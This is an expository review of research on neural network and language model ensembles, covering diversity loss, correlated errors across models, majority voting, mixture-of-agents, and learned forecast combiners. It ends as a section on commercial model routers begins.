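The usual ensemble of neural networks, a deep ensemble, consists of networks of one design that start from different random weights and train on the same data in different orders. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, compared an ensemble of four such networks with a single network of similar design and four times the width. The task was to sort small photographs into ten classes. Both systems had a Brier score, a squared error for probabilities, of about 0.084 on ordinary test images and 0.210 on a newly collected, harder set.

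The ensemble and the wide network also improved on the same images. For each photograph, Abe and colleagues measured how much each reduced the error of one small network. The two reductions correlated at 0.81 on the ordinary images and 0.76 on the new ones. Some correlation is automatic, because any better model improves most where the small network did badly. However, the ensemble and the wide network were about as similar as two equally accurate ensembles, which is hard to explain if having several members adds something a larger network lacks.

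Engineers often treat disagreement among members as a warning that an input is unfamiliar. Members disagreed more about images from new sources, but each member was also less certain about those images. At the same level of individual uncertainty, members disagreed almost as much about familiar images as about unfamiliar ones. Ensembles, even those that mixed different designs, were also as accurate on new data as one would expect from a single network with the same accuracy on the old data.

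Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, prove that this happens in a simpler class of models, called random-feature regressors. Such a model computes D random features of the input x and learns only a weight θⱼ for each:

h(x) = (1/√D) Σ θⱼ φ(ωⱼ, x).

Here φ is a fixed function and the random numbers ωⱼ never change, so the model resembles a neural network in which we train only the last layer.

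The theory covers overparameterized models, which have more features than training examples and can fit every example exactly. Among the exact fits, training selects the one with the smallest weights. All members learn from the same data and differ only in their random features. The proof also assumes that extreme feature values are rare and that the features are varied enough to make an exact fit possible. Unlike many earlier proofs, it doesn't require the features to follow a normal distribution.

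Under these assumptions, an infinite ensemble makes exactly the same prediction for every input as a single model with infinitely many features, because the predictions of small models scatter around the infinite model's prediction. Averaging M members divides the variance by M, and giving one model M times as many features has approximately the same effect. Dern and colleagues show that a finite ensemble is also likely to be close to a single model with the same total number of features, provided each member has many. If training adds a small penalty on large weights, the infinite ensemble and the infinite model can differ, but the gap grows at most in proportion to the penalty.

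Disagreement in such an ensemble measures how much a prediction would change if the model were larger, which generally doesn't show how much the model's designers should worry about a lack of data. When models have fewer features than examples, however, averaging acts like a penalty on large weights and usually improves predictions, which helps explain why older ensembles of simple models worked so well.

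*No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024) proves a related result. With a fixed total number of features and the best penalty, one large model has the lowest expected error, and dividing the features among more members raises that error. Neither proof covers networks that learn their own features, but Dern and colleagues found a similar, less clear-cut pattern in small neural networks trained on California house prices.

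### Members that offset one another

Training an ensemble's members together to directly reduce the ensemble's error, which is the error users care about, can make the ensemble less accurate than training them separately. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods for eight network designs on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Separate training gave higher accuracy for all eight, by 4.2 to 13.6 percentage points. Five ResNet-18 networks classified 68.1 percent of the test images correctly after separate training and 62.7 percent after joint training.

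The ambiguity decomposition suggests what goes wrong in joint training, which minimizes the members' average error minus their diversity. Nothing in this objective prevents both terms from growing together. When the predictions 8 and 14 became 5 and 17, their diversity quadrupled but the ensemble's answer stayed the same. Jeffares and colleagues call such offsetting "learner collusion", although it requires no intent.

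They looked for it in four regression datasets. For each member, they calculated the average difference between its predictions and the ensemble's, then subtracted that difference from the member's predictions. This leaves the ensemble's predictions unchanged, but under joint training it typically removed about half of the measured diversity.

The members had also become dependent on one another. Removing some at random increased the error only slightly after separate training but greatly after joint training. The same happens in the three-member example, where removing one member at random raises the expected squared error from 1 to 2.5 if the predictions are 8, 11 and 14, but to 7 if they are 5, 11 and 17.

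The loss of accuracy probably comes from offsets that vary with the input, which may cancel on the training examples but not on new cases. Constant offsets can't fully explain it, because in regression they cancel on new cases too. Jeffares and colleagues found that joint training widened the gap between training and test performance in image classification. This happened mainly when training was almost entirely joint, so a mixture with less joint training may still be useful. A high diversity score is weak evidence that an ensemble's members are independent unless it is calculated after subtracting the offsets.

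### Shared training and shared data

Training a large model from scratch several times is expensive. Developers can save money by copying a partly trained model and finishing each copy separately, for example to build an ensemble of reward models, which score answers during a language model's training. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured what this costs in diversity. They split small language models into copies at different points in training and gave each copy the remaining data in a different order. They defined spread as the members' average loss minus the ensemble's loss, and compared it with the spread of models trained separately from the start. The share of the spread that disappeared was approximately

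0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

where b/T is the fraction of training that the members have in common. Sharing the first tenth of training costs about 31 percent of the spread, sharing half costs 63 percent, and sharing nine tenths would cost about 82 percent. Most of the benefit is therefore gone well before the point at which developers usually start to adapt a finished model.

LoRA, which takes less compute, keeps the shared model fixed and trains a small set of additional weights for each member. When started from models 62.5 percent trained, LoRA reduced the spread by a further factor of two to four. Combined with the reduction given by the formula, this leaves roughly 8 to 15 percent of the spread of separately trained models.

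*Asymmetric Duos* (2025) reports that models adapted from one pretrained model tend to settle in the same "basin", a region of similar solutions with low loss. An extreme case is an ensemble whose members share a frozen network and differ only in a small final part, called a head. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) explains that the heads receive the same internal representation, labels and objective, so they can learn similar functions even if their weights differ.

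Ensemble members can become alike even when they start from different weights. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examines networks for data made of nodes and links, such as a map of roads. The members' weights were random at the start and still different after training, but the members computed nearly the same function, so combining them did little more than smooth out small differences.

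### Attempts to restore diversity

One remedy is to give each member different data, as Breiman's forests do with random samples. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) notes that this helps traditional models but often harms deep networks. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) tested a stronger version on image-generating diffusion models, training each member on only some classes of images. The members became more diverse and combining them helped more, but the ensemble still did no better than one model trained on all the data.

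Another remedy is to reward disagreement during training. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan et al., 2023) tested four ways of doing this in nearly 600 ensembles. Encouraging diversity helped small networks and harmed large ones, while discouraging it was often harmless for large networks. Large networks are already confident and correct about most inputs, so they can hardly disagree unless at least one of them gets worse. For example, if three members all give the right answer a probability of 0.99 and one then falls to 0.60, the average drops to 0.86.

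Combining different designs avoids this drawback, since each member can be as good as before. In more than 1,000 further ensembles, mixing designs improved results slightly, but using stronger members helped much more, even though they were usually less diverse.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found a similar result for language models. Rewarding diversity increased the spread at every model size, but the members' own losses rose enough to cancel most of the gain. For ensembles with a frozen network, *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* proposes encouraging the heads to differ only on inputs unlike the normal training data. This seems more promising than rewarding disagreement everywhere, because it doesn't push members to disagree on cases they already get right.

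### Where ensembles still help

Ensembles can beat a larger model when training data are scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained language models on only 200 million tokens, going over the same text several times. They estimated that the loss of a single model would never fall below 3.43, however large the model. For an ensemble of models with 300 million parameters each, the estimated limit was 3.34. Both limits are extrapolations, but an ensemble of three models that they did train had a loss below 3.43.

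The models that worked best in a large ensemble were not the best individually. Longer training and weaker penalties on large weights made each member fit its training data too closely, but lowered the ensemble's estimated limit to 3.27. Kim and colleagues suggest that a single network may learn only one of several useful features, while separate networks can learn different ones. Random-feature models can't show this effect because their features are fixed, which may be why ensembles look less useful in the theorems than they were here.

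Combining models can still improve accuracy when they share a starting point. Eight copies of Llama 3.2 3B, an open language model, each received further training on the same mathematical text. Combining them raised average accuracy on three mathematics tests from 35.8 to 40.6 percent. Combining two copies produced more than half of this gain, and going from four to eight added only 0.2 percentage points.

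Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, also found an advantage when models reused their data. Four language models had a loss 0.16 lower than one model of twice the width with the same training budget, which means about 15 percent lower perplexity. In their simplified theory, an ensemble of E members has an expected squared error of

C + (S − C)/E

where S is one member's expected squared error and C is the expected product of two members' errors on the same input. If S is 1 and C is 0.6, four members reduce the error to 0.7, and no number of members can reduce it below 0.6. Late in repeated training, S grows while C stays bounded, so there is more error for averaging to remove.

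With plentiful data, the evidence still favors one larger model in most cases. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared ensembles and single models with equal total size or training compute, and most ensembles had the higher loss. The gap narrowed as the models grew, and the researchers predict that ensembles will eventually do better. They present this as a challenge to the view that a larger model can replace an ensemble. So far this is mostly a forecast, although some ensembles outperformed the larger model on specialized material such as chess games and chemical notation.

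Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve a network, because training a single model to perform as well as an ensemble can be difficult. A hospital that already has a good network could reasonably train four more and average the predictions of all five. It would then need to test the ensemble as carefully as it would test one large network.

### What the number of members shows

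Voting helps Condorcet's fifteen voters a great deal if their mistakes are independent, but not at all if they always give the same answer. An ensemble of fifteen networks could be close to either case, and the number of networks doesn't show which.

A loss of diversity weakens the argument that an answer deserves trust because many members gave it. If networks share a design, data and starting point, a user has little reason to think that the others would have disagreed when one made a mistake. Members from different developers may be better checks on each other, though separately built language models can share mistakes too. The argument for relying on a tested record isn't weakened, since a test measures the ensemble's accuracy whatever its members have in common.

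Kim and colleagues also trained a single model with 300 million parameters on a mixture of the original text and text generated by an eight-member ensemble. This model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement over the best ordinary model of that size. A user who trusted the ensemble for its measured performance would have nearly as much reason to trust the single model, even though it has no other members to agree with it.

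## Whether different language models make the same mistakes

Language models from different companies vary in design, size and training, but in tests they often fail on the same questions and choose the same wrong answers. This makes their agreement weaker evidence that an answer is correct, and a short calculation shows by how much.

### What correlation costs

Suppose the errors of each of N members have variance s², and the errors of every pair have correlation r. The covariance of each pair is then rs². The sum of all N errors has variance Ns² + N(N − 1)rs², and dividing by N² gives the variance of their average:

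s²(r + (1 − r)/N).

Adding members shrinks the second term but leaves the first, so the variance never falls below rs². With independent errors, the average of n members would have variance s²/n. Setting the two variances equal shows how many independent members the N correlated ones are worth:

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

Fifteen members with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 15/8, or about 1.9, independent members. A thousand such members would still be equivalent to fewer than two. With a correlation of 0.1, fifteen would be equivalent to about six.

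*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) applies the same formula to voting, where it gives the variance of the share of voters who are right. If Condorcet's fifteen voters are each right 70 percent of the time and vote independently, their majority is right 95 percent of the time. In the beta-binomial, one common model of correlated votes, a correlation of 0.5 reduces that to about 72 percent, barely better than a single voter.

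In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli took the majority label of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

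Agreement was still informative, since the judges were right 90.9 percent of the time when all nine gave the same label. But independent judges of this quality would almost never all give the same wrong label. Some of the shared errors may be defensible, because Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree.

Correlation figures need careful reading because some researchers measure correlation between models' answers instead of their errors. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports that five models with a correlation of about 0.52 were worth roughly 1.6 independent evaluations. But that correlation is based on how often the models gave the same label, right or wrong. The same calculation would count five perfect models as one evaluation, because they would always agree.

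### Wrong answers that coincide

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared errors. It took the answers of several hundred models from two public leaderboards, HuggingFace and Helm, and looked at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Multiple-choice questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected if wrong models picked at random |
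|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair of models on HuggingFace and 97.5 percent of pairs on Helm agreed more often than expected from random picking. In a third dataset, 20 models rated 1,800 combinations of résumé and job description for fit. Where human ratings were available, Kim and colleagues subtracted them from the models' ratings to measure the models' errors. These errors had a correlation of about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies. By the formula above, no number of such raters would be worth more than about 1.5 independent ones.

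The leaderboard percentages show how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a question wrong, so they are not values of the correlation r, which depends on whether the models fail on the same questions. The rate of agreement expected from random picking is also easy to exceed, because exam writers include wrong options that are meant to be tempting.

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even after accounting for company and, where known, architecture and size. On Helm, a pair's agreement was about 5.5 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy, and 2.2 points higher if both models came from the same company. On HuggingFace, a shared company had the larger effect, at 6.6 points compared with 1.4 for accuracy. Buying models from different companies therefore gives some protection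 against shared mistakes, but less than a buyer might hope if she wants only the most accurate models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two good models agree often simply because both are right. If each is right 80 percent of the time on questions with four options, they would agree on about 65 percent of questions even if they were independent. The measure divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could be:

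(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models actually agree on 80 percent of questions, the result is (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.43. Goel and colleagues calculate agreement from the probabilities models give each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as similar.

One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to be the main cause of the rise.

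Faulty answer keys could explain part of the trend. If 3 of the official answers on a 100-question test are wrong, they account for 3 of a weak model's 40 errors, but 3 of a strong model's 10. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of them, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was right. But the models also agreed far more often than chance would predict on thousands of other questions, so faulty keys can't explain most of the effect.

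Shared mistakes also make models worse at grading one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers without an answer key. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 percent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51 percent right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41 percent. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after a correction for accuracy.

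Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by twenty firms, each of which interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the firms ranked people at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 percent got none. Some of these people were presumably unqualified and should have ranked low at every firm. But when models make the same mistakes, a good applicant whom one model underrates is less likely to find a firm whose model disagrees.

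### Similar answers to open-ended prompts

Models also give similar responses to questions that have no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer 100 open-ended prompts, 50 times each. They converted every response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists. The average similarity between two models' responses ranged from 71 to 82 percent. When the models were asked for a metaphor about time, most responses compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

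Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, doubt that these scores show models repeating the same ideas. Responses to the same prompt share a topic and a format, which makes them look alike even if their ideas differ. Between 20 and 32 percent of pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, which Jiang and colleagues treated as a sign of repetition. Jiang and colleagues' own pairs passed that level two to three times as often, so some effect remains. Nobody collected human answers to the same prompts, so it isn't clear how much more alike the models are than people would be.

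Schaeffer and colleagues found the metaphor of time as a river in 80.5 percent of the responses they collected from 15 newer models, but time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

This is indirect evidence at best about whether models fail independently. A metaphor can't be a wrong answer, and two models could write similar advertisements but make different mistakes in arithmetic.

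### Fifteen models on Colombian law

The benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested fifteen models without internet access on questions reviewed by legal experts, including 305 multiple-choice questions with four options. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Questions that only one model missed may inflate this figure, because a single wrong answer would count as full agreement.

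| | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Least accurate model | 57.7 |
| Average of the fifteen models | 74.6 |
| Vote of all fifteen | 84.3 |
| Most accurate model | 90.5 |
| At least one model right | 98.4 |

Fifteen independent models that were each right 75 percent of the time would have a correct majority in about 98 percent of cases. The actual vote's accuracy was about 14 percentage points lower. The result of a vote also depends on whether the models that are wrong choose the same option. Suppose six models are right and nine are wrong. The right answer wins by six votes to three if the nine divide evenly among the three wrong options, but loses by eight to six if eight of them choose the same one.

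The majority vote beat the average model by almost ten points and was more accurate than eleven of the fifteen models, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting doesn't help is too strong. Polling all the models makes sense for a law firm that doesn't know which one to buy, but a firm that had tested them would use Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was significantly more accurate than every other model.

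They also infer from the last row that the models collectively know nearly all the answers. The row is weak evidence for this, because at least one of fifteen people guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7 percent of the time. The hard part is telling which model to believe, and a vote can't do that when the wrong models agree with one another.

The shared failures had several causes. Among the ten hardest questions, two asked about a 2014 resolution whose text the prompt didn't include, and one depended on a court ruling more recent than the models' training data. Another had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Giving the models the missing documents would probably help with the first three, but the fourth question itself needs to be corrected. An engineer couldn't tell from the vote count alone which fix to make.

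### When every model fails

A model router or a vote can only output an answer that one of its member models gave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that the accuracy of such a system therefore can't exceed 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that every member gets wrong. Chen also proves that the correlations between pairs of models don't determine β.

The models' error rates and the correlations between their errors don't determine how often they all fail together or how often their majority is wrong. Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions, each is wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. In one case, all three are right on a quarter of the questions, and a different pair fails on each of the other three quarters. The models never all fail together, so β is zero, but their majority is wrong 75 percent of the time.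 In another case, all three fail on a quarter of the questions, and a different one fails alone on each of the other three quarters. Then β is 25 percent, and the majority is wrong only 25 percent of the time.

Chen tested 67 models, including most of the leading ones in mid-2026, and all of them missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is 5.2 percent, whereas a standard statistical model predicted 2.1 percent from the pairwise correlations. Because 17 problems is a small number, the true ratio of the observed rate to the predicted one is uncertain, but Chen estimates that it is between 1.7 and 3.4.

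Multiple-choice tests can hide failures that all models share, because some model will usually happen to pick the right option. When Chen asked a set of graduate-level science questions without the options, all the models failed on the same 12.7 percent of them. A developer can easily count such questions in a graded sample before building a vote or router, and the count limits how much either could gain.

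### Choosing members that differ

Developers could choose better members for an aggregate if they could tell in advance which models fail differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, try to predict this from ordinary responses, without an answer key or a look inside the models. They use file compression, which saves space by exploiting patterns, so two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately.

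1. Collect repeated responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts.
2. For two responses x and y to the same prompt, compress each one alone and then both joined together. If C is the compressed size, the distance between them is (C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / (the larger of the two). With sizes of 400 and 500 bytes alone and 700 together, the distance is (700 − 400)/500 = 0.6.
3. Shuffle the bytes of each response at random and calculate the distance again, repeating this twenty times. Shuffling keeps the length and the mix of characters but destroys the order.
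4. For each prompt, use all 703 pairs of models to predict the real distance from the shuffled one. Subtract the prediction and average what is left over the 100 prompts.

A positive score means that two models' responses differ more in the order of their text than their length and characters would suggest. The subtraction is essential because, without it, pairs with a larger distance shared slightly more wrong answers rather than fewer.

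Tieman and Markou call this "inferred generative-process diversity", on the theory that models that produce text in the same way also fail in the same way. The name suggests more than the statistic measures, since it is calculated from strings of characters. The statistic could reflect training, prompts or sampling settings, and it doesn't show how either model reached an answer.

Tieman and Markou then checked whether the score predicted shared wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. After they held accuracy and differences in meaning fixed, the average rank correlation was −0.216, with a 95 percent interval from −0.309 to −0.122. Pairs with a higher score tended to share fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, but this correlation accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in rank. It weakened to −0.128 and −0.106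 when they used better measures of meaning, and was also weaker with common compressors such as gzip.

Difference in meaning, the kind of diversity Jiang and colleagues studied, did not clearly predict independent errors. Its correlation with shared wrong answers was −0.019 when only accuracy was held fixed.

The practical test was a majority vote of five models. The system gave no answer unless at least three models agreed. Tieman and Markou took the 200 most diverse sets, by their score, from the 501,942 possible sets of five among 38 models and compared them with random sets of similar accuracy.

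| Per 100 questions | Similar accuracy, chosen at random | Chosen for diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 71.6 | 72.4 |
| Wrong | 12.7 | 11.4 |
| No majority | 15.7 | 16.2 |

The diverse sets gave about 10% fewer wrong answers, but less than one more correct answer per 100 questions. In roughly a third of the cases where they avoided a wrong answer, they gave no answer. The improvement is small, but it takes little extra work once someone has collected the responses. A bank that already polls five models could reasonably use the score to choose among equally accurate ones, but the score would be a poor reason to replace an accurate model with a weaker one.

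The method supports the view that people can judge an aggregate from the outside, because it improves a vote using only the members' outputs. It doesn't help anyone find the cause of a particular wrong answer. Tieman and Markou suspect that the effect is modest partly because today's models have so little diversity.

### Several models, or one model several times

A cheaper way to get several answers is to ask the same model repeatedly, since a language model's output is partly random. Since Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) published *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, researchers have disputed whether using different models works better. In a mixture of agents, several models answer a question and another model, the aggregator, uses their answers to write a new one. A mixture of only open models scored 65.1 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models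 follow instructions, while OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni scored 57.5 percent.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, compared combining answers from six different models with combining six answers from the best of them. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the mixture of models scored 59.1 percent and the best model's combined answers scored 65.7 percent. Alone, the best model scored 53.1 percent and the other five scored between 25.4 and 43.9 percent, so the mixture gave the aggregator many worse answers. Across a larger set of experiments, both quality and diversity improved the result, but quality had the stronger effect.

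Li and colleagues tested mixing under its most favorable conditions, using three models that specialized in general knowledge, code and mathematics, and a test that combined all three subjects. Repeating the model with the best overall average scored 59.69 percent. Only two of the thirteen mixtures did better, by 0.17 and 0.35 points. Repeating the right specialist for each subject scored at least 62.73 percent, but this requires knowing the subject of every question in advance.

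They also compared two models that scored almost the same on a general-knowledge test: Qwen2-7B got 66.2 percent and Llama-3.1-8B got 66.4. Aggregating six answers from the Qwen model gave 69.0 percent, six from the Llama model gave 71.3, and three from each gave 70.7. The mixture came second, but a developer could hardly have known from the models' individual scores which one to repeat, and mixing them avoided the risk of picking the worse one.

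Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict Li and colleagues, reporting in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* that two different agents can match or beat sixteen identical ones. However, their models were small, and their main comparison of models is between a mixture of three and the average of the three used separately. Li and colleagues compare mixtures with the best model, which is a harder test. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) made both comparisons for models that debate before answering. Most mixed groups did better than the worst group of identical models but worse than the best.

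Chen found that when the models were equally good, a group of different models beat repeated answers from one model. The errors in the repeated answers were more strongly correlated. But in most of Chen's tests, combining models rarely beat using the best model alone.

The result also depends on who or what chooses among the answers. A varied set is more likely to contain a correct answer, but this helps only if the aggregator selects it. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) argues that the earlier comparisons did not show this because they never varied the aggregation method. With a poor aggregator, six similar good answers may produce a better result than one excellent answer mixed with several bad ones.

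Li and colleagues collected 30 answers from Qwen2-7B, then added answers from a second model. Answers from the equally accurate Llama model raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Answers from a coding model that scored about 5 points lower on the test reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 points, although they also made the set more diverse.

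## What learned combiners and model routers have learned

Weak or similar members can do less harm to an aggregate if its combiner or router learns from past questions which members to use. A good test score shows that this learning helped, but not what the system learned. In several recent studies, closer analysis has changed what the score seems to mean.

### Merging fifteen forecasts

Douven took the statements for his fifteen models from Manifold Markets, a site where people bet play money on future events. Five of the models were small enough to run on a local computer, and the other ten were commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The models could not search the internet, so they relied on what they had learned in training.

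A model may reproduce an outcome from its training data instead of predicting it. Douven therefore fitted the combiners to 160 older questions and tested them on 94 questions with outcomes after September 1, 2025, by which time the training data of all fifteen models had ended. The table gives each method's squared error (the Brier score) and its AUC, which measures how well the method ranks true statements above false ones.

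| Method | Brier score (lower is better) | Forecasts on the right side of 0.5 (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.313 | 51.1 | 0.498 |
| Neural network | 0.264 | 60.6 | 0.657 |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 | 57.4 | 0.633 |

Both learned combiners had lower Brier scores than the mean and than every individual model. The neural network has about 3,100 parameters, far more than its number of training questions, while the logistic regression has one weight per model and a constant. Because the logistic regression did about as well, Douven concludes that most of the benefit comes from a weighted sum of the forecasts. A designer who wants to see each model's weight therefore seems to lose little by choosing logistic regression.

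Both combiners improved on the mean, but the network's forecast was better than the mean on 62 of the 94 questions and the logistic regression's on only 46. The logistic regression's larger average gain therefore came from a minority of questions on which it beat the mean by a lot.

### Turning the network into a formula

Douven also wanted to know what the neural network had learned, so he used symbolic regression to find a short formula that approximates its outputs.

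1. Retrain the network on the 196 questions in the original set of 208 that all fifteen models had answered, and record its forecasts.
2. Generate many random formulas from the models' forecasts, constants and operations such as addition and multiplication.
3. Keep the formulas that come closest to the network's forecasts, alter some at random and swap parts between them. Repeat this for many generations.
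4. Keep each formula that no simpler formula can match in accuracy. These formulas form what is known as the Pareto frontier.

Because the search is partly random, he ran it 50 times. The simplest useful formula was

σ(Gemini Pro's forecast − Claude Haiku 4.5's forecast)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If Gemini Pro gives a statement a probability of 0.8 and Haiku gives it 0.3, the formula's forecast is σ(0.5), or 0.62. On the 94 later questions it had a Brier score of 0.243, almost as good as the logistic regression with all fifteen models.

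Anyone with a calculator can follow this procedure. If both models are 95 percent sure that a statement is true, the formula returns 0.5. It uses only the difference between the two models, so it ignores how confident they are when they agree. A user who knew only the score would be unlikely to guess this.

The formula is less convincing as an explanation of the network. Douven doesn't report how closely the formula's forecasts match the network's, and the much longer formulas on the frontier used many more models. Rudin's objection to imitations therefore applies if someone uses the formula to explain the network, but not if they discard the network and forecast with the formula.

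### Error patterns or the best models

Douven argues that his combiners exploited the ways the models' errors differ, rather than picking out the few best models and ignoring the others. A model with poor forecasts can still be useful for this. Suppose two models both overestimate the chance of dramatic events by 0.2, but only one model's forecasts contain any information about politics. Subtracting the uninformative model's forecast from the other's removes the shared error and leaves the political information.

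His main evidence comes from the logistic regression. For each model, he measured how strongly its squared errors correlated with those of the other fourteen. Models with more independent errors tended to have larger absolute weights, with a rank correlation of 0.482. The rank correlation between absolute weight and individual performance was only −0.075. Nine of the fifteen weights were negative.

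The symbolic regression supports the same conclusion. All 50 runs used the four models with the best individual scores, but also three of the four with the worst. A system that simply relied on the best models would not need those three.

This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. With fifteen models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.52 to be significant at the 5 percent level, and this one is 0.482. Its approximate 95 percent interval runs from −0.04 to 0.80, while the interval for the correlation with performance runs from −0.57 to 0.46. The intervals overlap too much to show whether the combiner favored independence over accuracy.

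How the models are ranked also matters. Douven ranks them by Brier score, which penalizes overconfidence, but a combiner can correct overconfidence by pulling forecasts toward 0.5. The member models must still distinguish true statements from false ones, an ability that AUC measures directly. On the original 208 questions, Gemini Pro had the highest AUC of the fifteen models, 0.693, but ranked only fourth by Brier score. The formula could therefore be relying mainly on the model that best distinguishes true statements from false ones, with a correction from a second model.

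Some of Gemini Pro's skill was probably memory. Its forecasts were on the right side of 0.5 for 74.7 percent of the questions settled before its training data ended, and for 54.5 percent of the others. Rankings shifted for the same reason, with Claude Opus 4.6 falling from second on the original questions to ninth on the later ones. A combiner that had learned to defer to the best models could therefore have deferred to the wrong ones.

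### How much of the gain is caution

Always answering 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25. The plain mean and the neural network both did worse, with the network scoring 0.264. Each of the fifteen models did worse than the network. The models were too often confident in predictions that turned out to be wrong.

Replacing the mean with a constant 0.5 would have lowered its score by 0.063, compared with 0.072 for the logistic regression and 0.070 for the two-model formula. The constant would therefore have achieved about 90 percent of either gain without using any model. The formula can only produce forecasts between 0.27 and 0.73, because it applies σ to the difference between two probabilities, which lies between −1 and 1. Its squared error therefore never exceeds 0.53, while a forecaster who says 0.95 and is wrong has a squared error of 0.90.

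Caution doesn't fully explain the combiners' results, because moving every forecast toward 0.5 leaves their order, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. The AUC was 0.498 for the mean and 0.633 for the logistic regression. With 44 true and 50 false statements, a method that couldn't tell them apart would get an AUC as far from 0.5 as 0.633 only about 3 percent of the time. The combiners probably recovered some information that plain averaging had lost, but the logistic regression's Brier score was only 0.009 better than that of a constant answer.

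Better forecasts were possible, at least for people with current information. Manifold's prices from September 2024, when only 27 of the original 208 outcomes were known, had a Brier score of 0.204 on those questions. GPT-5.2, whose training data ended in the same month, scored 0.338.

There is another reason to trust the formula's score of 0.243 less. The network it imitates learned from the original 208 questions, which include 48 of the 94 test questions, or slightly fewer after the removal of incomplete rows. The search could therefore favor formulas that fit about half of the test. The logistic regression and the first network don't have this problem because they learned only from the 160 older questions. A score on the 46 questions that Douven added later would be a fair test of the formula, but he reports only the combined score.

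A fair baseline for all the combiners would be the plain mean, pulled toward 0.5 by an amount fitted on the older questions. If the logistic regression clearly beat this baseline, there would be much stronger evidence that it exploits patterns in the models' errors.

Even with these doubts, reading the weights is useful for maintenance. Suppose Anthropic improves Haiku so that it gives higher probabilities to true statements and lower ones to false statements. The formula subtracts Haiku's forecast, so this change would make the merged forecasts worse. An engineer who knew only the Brier score would probably expect the upgrade to help.

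### Commercial routers against a coin toss

Routing is harder than combining because a router must choose a model before any model has answered. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 questions in eight categories, including coding, mathematics and office work. These routers are mainly meant to save money by using expensive models only where they help.

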